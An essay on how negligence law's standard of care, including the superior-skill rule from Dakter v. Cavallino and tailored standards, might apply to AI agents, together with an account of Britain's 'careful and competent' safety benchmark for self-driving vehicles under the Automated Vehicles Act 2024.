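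The assistant missed a clause in the new lease that made her pay for roof repairs, and did not notice that the lease gave her no way to leave early. If the company had advertised only summaries of documents, the court might compare the assistant with a careful office worker, who would have found the repair clause because it was in plain English but might not have noticed the missing right to leave early. The office worker might also have suggested showing a 14-page lease to a solicitor before signing it. If the company had advertised "contract review to a solicitor's standard", both mistakes would probably be breaches.

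Her loss on the lease is purely financial, which would once have been a serious obstacle. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords recognised that a person can owe a duty to take care over a statement even when the only possible harm is financial. Weir described this as new law in *Tony Weir on the Case* (2012). She would still have to show that it was reasonable to rely on the company's assistant.

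The assistant told the user that the mole was harmless, but it was a melanoma. By analogy with *Philips*, a company that sold a general assistant did not offer a dermatologist's skill. But the assistant could have said that it could not tell and that she should see a doctor. By reassuring her, it took on a doctor's task, as the eye healer did, so a general practitioner is a fairer comparison than a layperson. A careful general practitioner would ask whether the mole had changed and would be reluctant to rule out cancer from a single photograph.

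If the company had advertised skin checks "as accurate as a dermatologist's", a court would compare the assistant with a dermatologist. In *Crits v. Sylvester* (1956), an Ontario case quoted by Alexi, the court expected a higher degree of skill from doctors who hold themselves out as specialists. Even then, the company would not be liable for every melanoma the assistant missed, since some look so ordinary that a competent dermatologist would miss them too.

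If two companies licensed the same model and it made the same mistake about the same mole, they could therefore face different legal outcomes because they advertised differently. That is fair to customers who chose between them based on what each promised. It makes less sense for someone who never saw the advertisements, such as a child whose parent photographed the mole.

### How narrowly to describe the task

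The result also depends on how the court describes the task, and judges have disagreed about this even in simple cases. Patrick Cogan, an Irish farmer, replaced a broken pane in a door at his home with ordinary glass. Professionals at the time should have used toughened safety glass, according to *Woman who lost eye in 2007 entitled to €200,000 damages* in The Irish Times. The glass later injured a visitor, who lost an eye.

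The High Court called Cogan "a reasonably competent amateur glazier", as The Advertiser reports, and dismissed her claim. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2017 and held him liable. It compared him with a reasonably competent tradesman because it thought *Wells* required that. Both courts applied *Wells* to the same pane of glass, and the result depended on whether they compared Cogan with an amateur or a tradesman.

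In *James v Butler* (2005), a labourer helping to build a neighbour's conservatory tightened a screw with his fingers and went to fetch a screwdriver. A rafter fell and injured the neighbour's eye. The trial judge thought a general labourer could reasonably have believed that the rafter was secure. According to the trade magazine *Building*, the Court of Appeal said that the standard depends on the activity, not on the kind of person doing it. The judges found the labourer liable because they looked at the single step of tightening a screw, which almost any handyman can do, although putting up a conservatory may be difficult.

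Courts may also describe a professional's task narrowly. New Law Journal's *Negligence* (2013) reports a case in which the court compared a surgeon with one who has the skill for "the surgery in question", rather than with surgeons in general. This approach seems to suit agents with uneven abilities, because it prevents a company from using an agent's excellent letters to excuse its poor reading of moles. If the court instead described the task as "answering questions", a good average would hide the agent's mistakes about moles.

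But a description of the task can also be too narrow. Suppose the assistant failed because the photograph was sideways. If the task is "interpreting sideways photographs of moles", the company could say that agents like this one usually fail at it, even though a doctor would just turn the photograph round. A sensible limit is to include only difficulties that would affect a competent person doing the work. The description should therefore include blur, because a doctor would struggle with it too and ask for a better picture, but not the angle, which is a difficulty only for the agent.

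It also helps to describe the job as the customer would when handing it over. Mustill based the standard in *Wilsher* on what patients could legitimately expect for the task the doctor undertook, and the photographer expected someone to look at a mole. That description would not have settled the Irish case, where everyone could agree that the job was replacing a pane of glass. How dangerous the job is may be a better guide there. Revision World says courts use the amateur standard only for jobs an amateur may reasonably attempt, and that is easier to argue for writing a letter than for ruling out cancer.

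### Disclaimers

If advertising can raise the standard of care, companies will be tempted to lower it with disclaimers. Section 299A expressly allows for people who claim less skill than usual. In a 1931 ruling in SierraLII, a man with no training, who claimed none, tried without payment to refloat a sunken motor launch and tow it to safety. He owed only the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take with his own property.

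If the company prints "not medical advice" under every answer, a court that accepts the notice might compare the assistant with a careful layperson instead of a general practitioner. The assistant would still tell the photographer that her melanoma is harmless. The notice makes her safer only if she sees a doctor because of it, and she probably won't if she has already seen it under 200 answers about recipes and invoices. Goddard's rule was easier to defend because people know that a jeweller is not a surgeon, while an assistant that writes fluently about skin cancer may sound like a doctor despite the notice.

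Courts sometimes let a disclaimer defeat a claim. The bank in *Hedley Byrne* won because it had given its careless credit reference "without responsibility". But the harm there was financial, and British legislation prevents a business from using a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It is less clear how this rule applies to a notice that only describes the service modestly, since the company can say it never promised more. People who never agreed to the notice have the strongest case for ignoring it.

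A warning doesn't always discharge the duty either. A column in *Building* about *Moon v Garrett* says that a householder who puts up a sign about a deep pit in the path must still keep visitors reasonably safe from falling into it. Judge Cahill made a related objection when dissenting in *Bailey v. Edward Hines Lumber Co*, an American case about an industry body's instructions for bracing wooden roof trusses. The majority seemed to accept the body's own labels for the instructions, such as "guide" and "advisory", but Cahill thought the court should look at what the document actually showed builders.

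A court could treat the assistant the same way and give more weight to its answer than to the notice underneath. If the company says its assistant does not diagnose, it can train the assistant to decline and send people to a doctor. If the assistant keeps telling people their moles are harmless, the company is still offering diagnoses.

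## The professional truck driver in Dakter v. Cavallino (2015)

A company must provide any skill it advertises, but an agent may also have a skill that nobody advertised, such as reacting faster than any person can. American courts apply the superior-skill rule, under which anyone with more than ordinary knowledge or skill must use it with reasonable care. The Wisconsin Supreme Court explained the rule at length in *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015).

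On 29 May 2008 Ronald Dakter was driving north through Elroy, Wisconsin, and stopped at a junction to turn left. A van coming the other way had also stopped to turn left. Dale Cavallino was driving a 65-foot truck behind the van and intended to go straight. Dakter turned across the road, hit the truck and was seriously injured. The opinion leaves open whether the van had already turned or Cavallino had changed lanes to get round it.

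Cavallino had been driving trucks for 31 years, and Dakter's lawyer called experts on what truck drivers know. A retired instructor said a truck takes longer to stop when its trailer is empty, as Cavallino's was. He also said truck drivers should cut their speed by a third on a wet road, which Cavallino had not done. A safety consultant thought Cavallino had left too little distance to the vehicle in front. The defence's expert replied that driving as slowly as the official guidance requires can be dangerous, because traffic backs up and other drivers don't expect a truck to be going so slowly.

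Many careful motorists don't know that an empty trailer takes longer to stop, so it mattered whom the jury compared Cavallino with. The trial judge told the jury that Cavallino had to use the care, skill and judgment of a reasonable semi truck driver with a commercial licence. Dakter's lawyer had modelled the wording he proposed on Wisconsin's standard instruction for nurses and licensed technicians.

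After a ten-day trial, the jury put 65% of the fault on Cavallino and 35% on Dakter, and assessed Dakter's losses at just under $1.1 million. Subtracting 35% for Dakter's own fault leaves about $714,000.

### The same standard in different circumstances

Cavallino asked for a new trial, arguing that the instruction held him to a higher standard than the other driver. Both sides had agreed before the trial that every driver owes ordinary care. He argued that juries should consider special skill only in malpractice cases, where a professional provides a service to the claimant. He also argued that a standard that varied with each driver's experience would be unworkable.

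The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. Ordinary care is the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances, and the driver's skill is one of those circumstances. A driver who knows that an empty trailer needs more room to stop, and doesn't leave more room, has failed to take ordinary care, even though a motorist who didn't know this might do the same thing without being careless.

The court found support in two versions of the *Restatement*. Section 289 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) requires people to recognise a risk if a reasonable person with their own superior attention, perception, memory, knowledge, intelligence or judgment would recognise it. Section 12 of the *Restatement (Third)* (2010) is broader and treats any skill or knowledge beyond what most people have as a circumstance to consider when deciding whether someone behaved as a reasonably careful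 person would.

This rule is separate from the professional standard, which compares a truck driver with other competent truck drivers regardless of his ability. Both can apply to the same person, since a truck driver who knows more than his peers must also use that extra knowledge. The court applied both to Cavallino. Federal regulations required him to know about 20 subjects, including speed management and emergency manoeuvres, before he could get his licence.

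A truck driver who does no more than a careful motorist would do may be in breach, so in practice the law demands more of him. The wording still makes some difference, because a juror who hears "higher standard" may think that Cavallino should have avoided any collision that a superb driver could have avoided. According to a comment on Section 289, he only had to use his superior qualities "in a manner reasonable under the circumstances".

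When Wisconsin's Court of Appeals heard the case in 2014, it accepted that a jury may consider superior skill, but saw some danger that the instruction would suggest a separate, higher standard for truck drivers. It thought the jurors were at least as likely as not to have understood the instruction correctly. To be safe, it assumed the instruction was wrong, but it upheld the verdict because any error was not serious enough to justify a new trial. The state Supreme Court was less worried, because the trial judge had told the jury repeatedly, just before and just after the disputed passage, that everyone owes ordinary care. It conceded that the instruction could perhaps have been clearer.

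Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but thought the instruction was wrong. She reasoned that doctors and lawyers work in places where everyone doing the job needs special skills, but truck drivers share the road with everybody else, and a person with an ordinary licence may drive a large moving truck. She would have held all drivers to the same standard of ordinary care. She considered the error harmless, partly because the defence's own expert had accepted that the driving was reckless if Dakter's account was true.

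Her argument explains why the law needs a minimum standard for everyone on the road, as the English court insisted in Mrs Weston's case. It is a less convincing reason to let an expert ignore what he knows. Other road users are safer if every driver is at least competent, and they are safer still if the truck driver slows down because his trailer is empty.

### Having a skill and failing to use it

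Justice Annette Ziegler, joined by Justice Michael Gableman, agreed with the majority but wanted to limit the decision. She wrote that the instruction was right only because Cavallino was driving a truck at the time, and that it would have been an error if he had been driving his own car, even though he would have been just as experienced.

A skill therefore exposes its owner to liability only if it was relevant to what he was doing and he failed to use it as a reasonable person would. If Cavallino had slowed down, kept his distance, braked promptly and still hit Dakter's car, his 31 years of experience would not have made him negligent.

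American courts have applied the rule inconsistently. Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016), in *Personalizing Negligence Law*, contrast two cases. A Massachusetts court expected more of a hockey coach because of his experience, while a Maryland court approved an instruction not to hold a professional racing driver to a higher standard. On the Wisconsin view, the Maryland instruction is literally correct, because there is no higher standard. But a jury could easily take it to mean that the racing driver's skill was irrelevant, the opposite of the mistake the Wisconsin appeal judges feared.

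The Washington Court of Appeals considered the question in 2025, in a claim against a company called Sierra over its truck driver's conduct. Sierra argued that a commercial licence does not increase the duty of care, and the trial judge dismissed the claim without a trial. According to FMG Law's *Washington Court of Appeals Incorporates Special Skills of CDL Truck Drivers*, the appeal judges thought a reasonable jury could find the driver negligent despite having the right of way, because operating a semi truck requires special knowledge. As in Wisconsin, the court treated using that knowledge as part of ordinary care.

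English judges have been more hesitant to hold people with unusual skill to a higher standard. In *Duchess of Argyll v Beuselinck* (1972), a claim against a solicitor, Mr Justice Megarry wondered whether a client who pays for an outstanding lawyer can expect more than ordinary competence. He thought a uniform standard suited the general law of negligence better than a contract with a particular lawyer, but he did not have to decide the question.

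Courts have had less trouble with unusual knowledge. *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968) concerned a factory worker who died of cancer after years of exposure to mineral oil. The factory's doctor knew about the risk but did not arrange regular examinations or warn the workers. Mr Justice Swanwick held the employer liable and said that an employer who knows more than most about a danger may have to take more than the usual precautions.

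Knowledge is easier for a court to assess than skill. A document can show what the factory doctor knew, and his knowledge would not have changed from day to day, but a brilliant lawyer or driver performs better on some days than others. A company that runs AI agents may be judged on both. Its records of past failures are like the doctor's knowledge, while the agent's quick reactions are more like the lawyer's talent.

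### Who should take more care

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Porat would go much further than the Wisconsin court. They want to replace the reasonable person with a "reasonable you", a standard of care that courts would fit to each defendant's abilities and the risks they create. Courts once had no practical way to measure those abilities and risks, but Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that large collections of personal data now make it possible.

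They illustrate the idea with an accident that costs the victim $100. People can take low, medium or high care, and each level costs skilled people a third of what it costs unskilled people. The totals below add the cost of care to the expected cost of the accident.

| Level of care | Chance of accident | Cost of care, skilled | Total, skilled | Cost of care, unskilled | Total, unskilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
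| Low | 22% | $3 | $25 | $9 | $31 |
| Medium | 10% | $8 | $18 | $24 | $34 |
| High | 2% | $13 | $15 | $39 | $41 |

If the law must set one standard for everybody, medium care is best. With equal numbers of skilled and unskilled people, the average total is $26. If the law can fit the standard to the person, it should require high care from the skilled and low care from the unskilled, which brings the average down to $23.

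However, this saving can occur even when accidents become more common. If everyone obeys the law, the average chance of an accident rises from 10% to 12%, because the unskilled now have accidents 22% of the time. Society still saves money because unskilled people spend so much less on care.

The result changes if unskilled people would have ignored the medium standard anyway. Suppose they are liable only for the accidents that medium care would have prevented. Low care then costs them $9 plus $12 in expected damages, which is less than the $24 that complying would cost, so a sensible unskilled person takes low care and pays the damages. The average chance of an accident under a single standard is then already 16%, and a tailored standard reduces it to 12% by making the skilled take more care.

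Ben-Shahar and Porat also consider a hybrid rule that raises the standard for skilled people but never lowers it for anyone. If everyone obeys, the average chance of an accident falls to 6% and the average total is $24.50. That costs more than full tailoring but prevents half of the accidents. The hybrid rule also avoids encouraging unskilled people to do more of a dangerous activity, as a lower standard might by leaving more of the cost with their victims. American courts already do something close to this. According to a comment on Section 12, they generally ignore a person's below-average judgment, knowledge or skill.

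### A penalty for becoming skilled

An obvious objection to expecting more of skilled people is that it gives everyone a reason to stay unskilled. In the example, when an unskilled person trains under fully tailored standards, the total cost falls from $31 to $15, so society gains $16. But the person's own spending on care rises from $9 to $13, so nobody would train, even if the course were free. Ben-Shahar and Porat add that companies might prefer to hire less skilled workers for dangerous jobs. A single medium standard removes the problem, because training cuts the cost of complying from $24 to $8 and the person who trains keeps the whole $16.

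They suggest that a court could base the standard on the skill people should have acquired rather than the skill they have. People would then gain no advantage by staying unskilled, but the court would have to know how much training was worth paying for.

The professional standard has a similar effect but requires much less information. A truck driver who skips the lesson on wet roads gains no legal advantage, because the jury will compare him with truck drivers who attended it. The penalty for skill is therefore a problem mainly for people who are more skilled than their trade requires.

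It is also smaller under a rule that only raises the standard. An unskilled person then spends $24 on medium care and a skilled person spends $13 on high care, so training still saves $11. That is less than the $19 society would gain, so some worthwhile training may not happen, but nobody is better off for being bad at the job. People also have other reasons to improve, such as higher pay and not wanting to hurt anyone.

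Another objection is that the example may misdescribe skill. It assumes that skilled people can take care with less effort. Charles Korsmo pointed out that, taken literally, this would let bad drivers go faster than good ones. In *Lost in Translation*, Korsmo (2013) argued that legal scholars had concentrated on this version of skill and neglected another, which leads to sharply different rules. In the other version, a good driver causes fewer accidents than a bad driver who is taking the same care. Korsmo (2024) develops this version into a full model in *Tailoring the Negligence Standard and a New Model of Injurer Skill*.

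Ben-Shahar and Porat also work through this possibility. They keep the average cost of each level of care but assume that safe people have half the average chance of an accident and risky people have one and a half times the average. Under these assumptions, safe people should take low care, at a total cost of $17, and risky people should take high care, at $29. The incentive to improve also reverses. A risky person who becomes safe would cut their spending on care from $26 to $6 under tailored standards, but would spend $16 either way under a single standard.

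So whether the law should require more of an able person depends on what the ability does. If it makes a precaution easier to take, the person should take it more often. But if it makes the whole activity safer, other precautions may be less necessary. Many abilities, such as an AI agent's reactions, do both.

### Fast reactions and poor judgment

Suppose a company runs delivery vans that drive themselves. The agent in charge of a van usually reacts to a hazard in half a second, while a careful human driver takes a second and a half. At 30 miles an hour, the agent needs about 20 metres to stop and the human about 33. (This assumes that both have the same brakes, which slow the van by 7 metres per second every second.)

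One evening a cyclist falls off 25 metres ahead of a van driven by an AI agent. The agent takes 1.2 seconds to react, so it needs 29 metres to stop and hits the cyclist. A careful human would have hit the cyclist too, so a court that compared the agent with an ordinary driver would find no breach. Under the superior-skill rule, the court would ask why the agent didn't react in half a second when it was able to, and the company might well be liable. The question is practical because robotaxis struck pedestrians in 2023 and 2026.

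The company could reply that the agent lacked this skill in that evening's conditions. This excuse would sound weak for a human driver, because someone who normally reacts quickly and is slow one evening was probably not paying attention. An agent's attention doesn't lapse in that way, but it may react slowly every time it sees a cyclist in dark clothes at dusk. Section 289 applies to the superior qualities a person actually has, and whether an agent with jagged capability has a given quality may change from one street to the next.

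Engineers can run the agent's software on the same recording many times, which gives a court evidence it lacked about Cavallino. If the agent nearly always reacts in half a second, it failed to use a skill it had on the night of the accident. If it is always slow at dusk, it lacked the skill, and the court would have to apply the ordinary standard or ask whether the developer should have tested the agent at dusk.

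Suppose the van approaches an ice-cream van parked outside a school on a summer afternoon. A careful human driver would guess that children might run out and would slow to 15 miles an hour. At that speed, the driver could stop in about 13 metres. The agent sees a parked vehicle and carries on at 30. A child runs into the road 16 metres ahead. The agent reacts faster than any human could, but it needs 20 metres to stop and hits the child.

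The company cannot use the agent's fast reactions to excuse its poor judgment. A human driver at 30 miles an hour would have hit the child much harder, but a careful human would have been driving more slowly. Courts make no allowance for below-average judgment, so it does not matter that the agent is bad at predicting what children will do.

### Is the asymmetry fair?

The company might complain that it is liable when its agent does worse than a careful person, and may also be liable when its agent does as well as one but could have done better. As a result, it may be liable for a larger share of its collisions than human drivers are for theirs.

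For example, suppose that human drivers have ten collisions over a certain distance and are negligent in six, and that a court finds a breach in every collision the agent has. If the agent has four collisions over the same distance, the company pays for fewer collisions than the human drivers do. If it has seven, the company pays for more, although the agent is safer. If that happened often, the rule could delay the switch from human drivers to safer agents.

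The company can also argue that nobody expects a cyclist to care whether the van that hit them had an average driver or a superhuman one. But the cyclist can fairly answer that the agent's quick reactions were already installed and using them would have added almost no burden. Staying perfectly alert for hours exhausts a human driver, which is one reason the law doesn't demand it. Under the Hand formula, the burden of the precaution is much smaller for the agent, so a smaller risk is enough to require it.

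The incentive objection is more serious for companies than for truck drivers, because a company can decide how capable its agent should be. If a faster agent brings more liability, a developer might delay the upgrade, or avoid measuring reaction times so that nobody can prove what the agent could do. Upgrading would usually prevent enough accidents to outweigh the added liability, and customers will pay for a better agent. But a company with an old, slow agent should not escape liability simply because the agent performed as well as it could.

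A court could deal with that by asking whether the company should have updated its software. Suppose an update costs £50 a year for each van and reduces the annual chance of a £200,000 injury by one in a thousand. The expected saving is £200 a year for each van, so a company that knows about the update and refuses to install it is negligent. The suggestion that courts look at the skill people ought to have acquired is workable here because a software update has a price and developers can test what it does.

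Making no allowance for weakness is also less harsh than it looks, because a company can compensate in another way, as a learner can by slowing down. Ben-Shahar and Porat give the example of a paralysed driver, who may have to install special steering or brakes that other drivers don't need. If the delivery agent can't tell an ice-cream van from any other parked van, the company can make it slow to 15 miles an hour whenever it passes a parked van. At that speed its quick reactions would let it stop in about 7 metres, roughly half the distance a careful human would need. Deliveries would take longer, because the agent would slow down for every parked van and most of them don't sell ice cream.

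## Britain's "careful and competent" test for self-driving vehicles

Courts usually judge driving after a crash, but a government that licenses self-driving vehicles has to decide beforehand whether a vehicle drives well enough. The vehicle may react faster than people but be worse at guessing what a child will do. Britain's benchmark is a careful and competent human driver, a phrase from its criminal law.

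### The self-driving test

Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it is designed or adapted to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is watching the vehicle or the road in order to step in immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

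A vehicle might pass the test on a dry motorway but fail it in a snowy village, so Section 4 requires each authorisation to specify the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes. These make up its operating domain, the conditions in which it may drive itself.

"Acceptably safe" is vague, so Section 2 requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before the minister can authorise any vehicle.

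A vehicle could meet either aim without meeting the other. One that drove worse than a careful person would still make the roads safer overall if it mostly replaced drunk drivers. But if a vehicle drove as well as a careful person and was so cheap that people gave up buses and trains for it, the extra traffic could cause more injuries than before.

The minister can later suspend, withdraw or change an authorisation. The grounds include that the vehicle has broken traffic law, or that it no longer passes the test in all its authorised locations and circumstances, which seems to mean that failing in one is enough. The minister could then remove that location from the authorisation and let the vehicle continue elsewhere.

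### Careful drivers and average drivers

Under the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, people drive dangerously if their driving falls far below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, and if the danger would be obvious to such a driver. Parliament added this definition in 1991. The *Road Safety Act 2006* then defined careless driving as driving that falls below the same standard. Every motorist in Britain therefore has to meet this standard, and falling below it can be a crime.

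The criminal law also makes some adjustments for knowledge and skill. A court deciding whether driving was dangerous must consider anything the driver actually knew, as the judge did with the factory doctor who knew about the risk of cancer. It compares specially trained police drivers on police business with a careful constable with the same training. An officer may therefore drive in ways that would count as dangerous driving by other people, but must use the training, as Cavallino had to use what he knew about empty trailers. Sections 1 and 2 of the 2024 Act contain no such adjustment for a vehicle that reacts faster than any person.

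A careful driver is safer than the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or reckless. Suppose careful drivers account for nine in every ten miles driven and have 2 collisions per million miles, while other drivers have 12. The average is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 collisions per million miles. A self-driving vehicle with 2.5 collisions per million miles would be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one.

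Before Parliament passed the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on three standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The government later proposed the competent and careful standard, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed.

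### Why the draft goes no higher

The Act allows a stricter standard, because it calls for safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, proposes "equivalent" as a minimum.

The department's main reason for not setting a higher standard is that nobody has defined one. Respondents suggested behaviours that might characterise a higher standard, but many were already on the list for a careful and competent driver. The department also expects a stricter British rule would delay vehicles that would make the roads safer, because developers would have to do more than the international rules require.

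The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has drawn up those rules in a regulation on automated driving systems. Its benchmark is almost the same: the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In June the department expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if adopted. The regulation also covers the manufacturer's safety management and test methods, and requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The British principles focus on the vehicle's behaviour. If a vehicle needs both approvals, regulators have to be satisfied with both its behaviour and its manufacturer's conduct, whereas a court may look at only one of these.

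Choosing "equivalent" means that, where a vehicle is better than people, the government could permit driving that a court later calls careless. The delivery van reacted to a fallen cyclist more slowly than it could have, but it matched a careful human, so on that evidence it would meet the proposed standard. Under the superior-skill rule, the company might still have to pay for the cyclist's injuries.

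### The ten principles

The department collected descriptions of good driving from people who had answered an earlier call for evidence and from workshops with the public. It grouped them into five themes: control of the vehicle, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. It then drafted ten principles, some of which apply only to machines. Under the draft, a self-driving vehicle should:

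1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to using the road;
2. keep control at all times, including when something unexpected happens;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably and signal what it is going to do;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
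8. respond safely to the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design, and have a plan for when it might exceed them;
10. suit the territory where it will operate.

The last principle also covers comparisons with human drivers. Any human data should come from similar places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so a company could not satisfy the principle by showing that its cars beat the average driver in Phoenix. The London Assembly Transport Committee raised a similar concern in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). It was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complicated streets, where several companies want to launch driverless passenger services.

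The department left out some proposed principles. It thought the ability to drive without human monitoring was already implicit. It preferred to deal with cybersecurity and explainability (how well people can find out why a vehicle acted as it did) elsewhere in the regulations. Other rules will cover seat belts, software updates and cooperation with investigators. Of the 61 people and organisations that had answered a question about the main exclusions in 2025, 61% agreed with them and 26% disagreed. Most of those who disagreed wanted a principle on cybersecurity or explainability.

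The draft has no numerical target either, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Such a target would be hard to check, because serious crashes are rare and no company yet runs self-driving vehicles at scale in Britain. Suppose careful drivers cause one serious injury every 10 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without causing any to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A pilot scheme with 50 cars, each covering 30,000 miles a year, would need 20 years. If one in ten of those injuries is to a cyclist, showing the same for cyclists would take 300 million miles.

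The government says little about vehicles that are better than people at some parts of driving and worse at others. It expects them to notice some hazards earlier and react faster, and never to be tired or drunk. It also accepts that they may sometimes drive in ways that look and feel different from human driving, that this may introduce new risks, and that nobody should expect zero collisions. But the draft gives no rule for whether a strength in one behaviour can make up for a weakness in another. Under the draft, the minister must have "particular regard" to the principles, so a vehicle that did badly on one would not automatically fail the test.

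### The objection to averages

Respondents to the 2025 call for evidence were more direct about uneven ability. The call ran from June to September and drew 80 responses, from 65 organisations and 15 individuals. No disability group or academic institution replied, although several questions concerned disabled people and research evidence. The Department for Transport's summary of the responses, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), records the main arguments without naming who made them.

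Many respondents objected to judging the vehicles by an overall improvement in safety, because it could hide a decline for some people. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 80 people in cars and 20 cyclists a year, and the self-driving vehicles that replace them injure 30 of each. Total injuries fall by 40%, but injuries to cyclists rise by half. Several respondents wanted the government to break down incidents by type of road user so that it would notice such a rise.

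Of the 59 respondents who answered a question about fairness, 85% wanted a safety principle on it. The department responded with the sixth principle, which may not give them everything they asked for. The consultation paper says that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group, but the principle rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk. A developer could argue that a small increase in risk for cyclists is proportionate if everyone else becomes much safer.

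Some respondents pointed out that self-driving vehicles might behave less variably than people do, and so be consistently wrong in certain situations. If one human driver fails to notice a wheelchair user at dusk, the next will probably see them, but every passing vehicle in a fleet with this weakness may miss them. Respondents also feared that sensors might miss children because children are short, and that a vehicle might not detect when it has misinterpreted its surroundings.

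Some companies and trade bodies doubted that comparisons with human drivers were useful at all. The technology trade association techUK argued that no single metric works for every vehicle in every operating domain, and that direct comparisons with ordinary crash statistics would be largely ineffective until self-driving vehicles are as widespread as human drivers. It preferred to rely on the UN regulation. Its objection to a single metric is reasonable, but relying on the UN regulation would leave more of the definition of safe driving to manufacturers.

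The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have published its response yet. ITS UK, an industry body, supports the draft as a foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical rules on evidence. In June the department expected the wider regulatory system to be in place in the second half of 2027.

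### What the public takes the phrase to mean

The department also paid for a study of how the public understands the benchmark. Consultants held six workshops with 84 people in total, one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a Norfolk village. Participants questioned an expert, looked at casualty figures, discussed driving scenarios and completed surveys before and after. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports the results and states that the sample is not nationally representative.

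The share of participants who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for self-driving vehicles rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. The share who agreed that one standard could apply to both people and vehicles rose from 55% to 89%.

Much of that support probably came from how the researchers explained the benchmark. Participants accepted it only once they understood that it was a higher standard than average driving, and the researchers used a chart that presented it as a "golden standard". Their report also recommends telling people that it is equivalent to "the very best drivers". That is hard to reconcile with the criminal law, where careful and competent driving is the minimum for everybody. If people support the benchmark because they think it means the top few per cent of drivers, they may be disappointed by a vehicle that drives only as well as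 the law requires them to.

Participants disagreed about how high the standard was, even after discussing it. One thought half of drivers already met it, while others wanted it to mean the top 5%. Most drivers in the study believed most British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. When the researchers described a crash, participants rarely accepted any excuse and tended to assume a careful and competent driver would have avoided it.

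Participants found it much easier to describe behaviour than to discuss statistics. They mentioned anticipating hazards, driving to suit the conditions and being considerate. Some wanted "common sense" or "intuition", which is harder to put in a regulation. One participant suggested the advanced driving test as a model, and others liked the idea. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar standard for automated lane-keeping systems, which would define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

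Participants also expected self-driving vehicles to meet the human standard and to outperform people where computers have an advantage, such as in reaction time and seeing in every direction. This is close to the superior-skill rule, although participants did not mention the law. A separate survey suggests that many other people want self-driving vehicles to be safer than a competent and careful driver. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 37% of respondents said they would use a vehicle that was as safe as such a driver. That rose to 57% for a slightly safer vehicle and about three quarters for a much safer one.

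Of the 84 workshop participants, 35 chose independent certification as the evidence they would trust most, and 16 chose real-world safety results. The participants did not want companies to assess themselves.

### Permission and compensation

The 2024 Act's self-driving test determines which vehicles may drive themselves. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers who pays when one of them hurts somebody. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay, and the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

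Suppose an authorised delivery van hits a cyclist. She has to show that the van was driving itself and caused the accident, but not that a careful driver would have avoided her. If she was partly to blame, a court can reduce her damages, as it did for Mr Nettleship. Fault may also matter in deciding causation. If she swerved in front of the van, the court might have to consider how the van should have driven to decide which of them caused the collision.

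The standard of care matters more once the insurer has paid, because it can try to recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to the cyclist, such as the developer. The developer would probably point to the government's authorisation as evidence that it had been careful. But Sections 1 and 2 do not make authorisation a defence, and the government would have approved the van's driving in general, not what it did that evening. To show that the van drove badly, the insurer would need to know why it hit her, and the missing principle on explainability could have helped it find out.

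The ten principles might influence such a dispute indirectly. The department suggests they could help the minister judge whether a vehicle drove well enough in a particular collision and whether to penalise the company. A court hearing the insurer's claim might find the minister's assessment useful, though it would still have to apply the law of negligence or product liability.

### A list or a single score

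A list of behaviours exposes uneven ability better than one overall score does. The van that drove past the ice-cream van at 30 miles an hour might have a low collision rate because it reacts so quickly. A regulator who examined how it predicts hazards could discover that it fails to predict that children may run out. The regulator can also do this before the van has hurt anyone, whereas a collision rate is reliable only after a great many miles.

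However, the draft puts predicting, detecting and responding to hazards in a single principle. Suppose a tester stages 1,000 hazards and the van handles 980 safely, more than a careful driver would. If all 20 failures involve children hidden behind parked vehicles, the van has passed on hazards in general but failed on the one that matters most outside a school. The list of principles still allows strong results to hide weak ones, but within each principle instead of across all driving. A court has the same difficulty when it decides whether a task was "answering questions" or looking at a mole.

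The government's behavioural tests also come from assessments designed for people. Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle certification agency have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, at first for commercial pilot schemes. A short drive reveals less about an agent with jagged capability than about a person, so the agent needs many more tests. Simulation makes it practical to run them, but people still have to think of the situations to include, such as an encounter with an ice-cream van.

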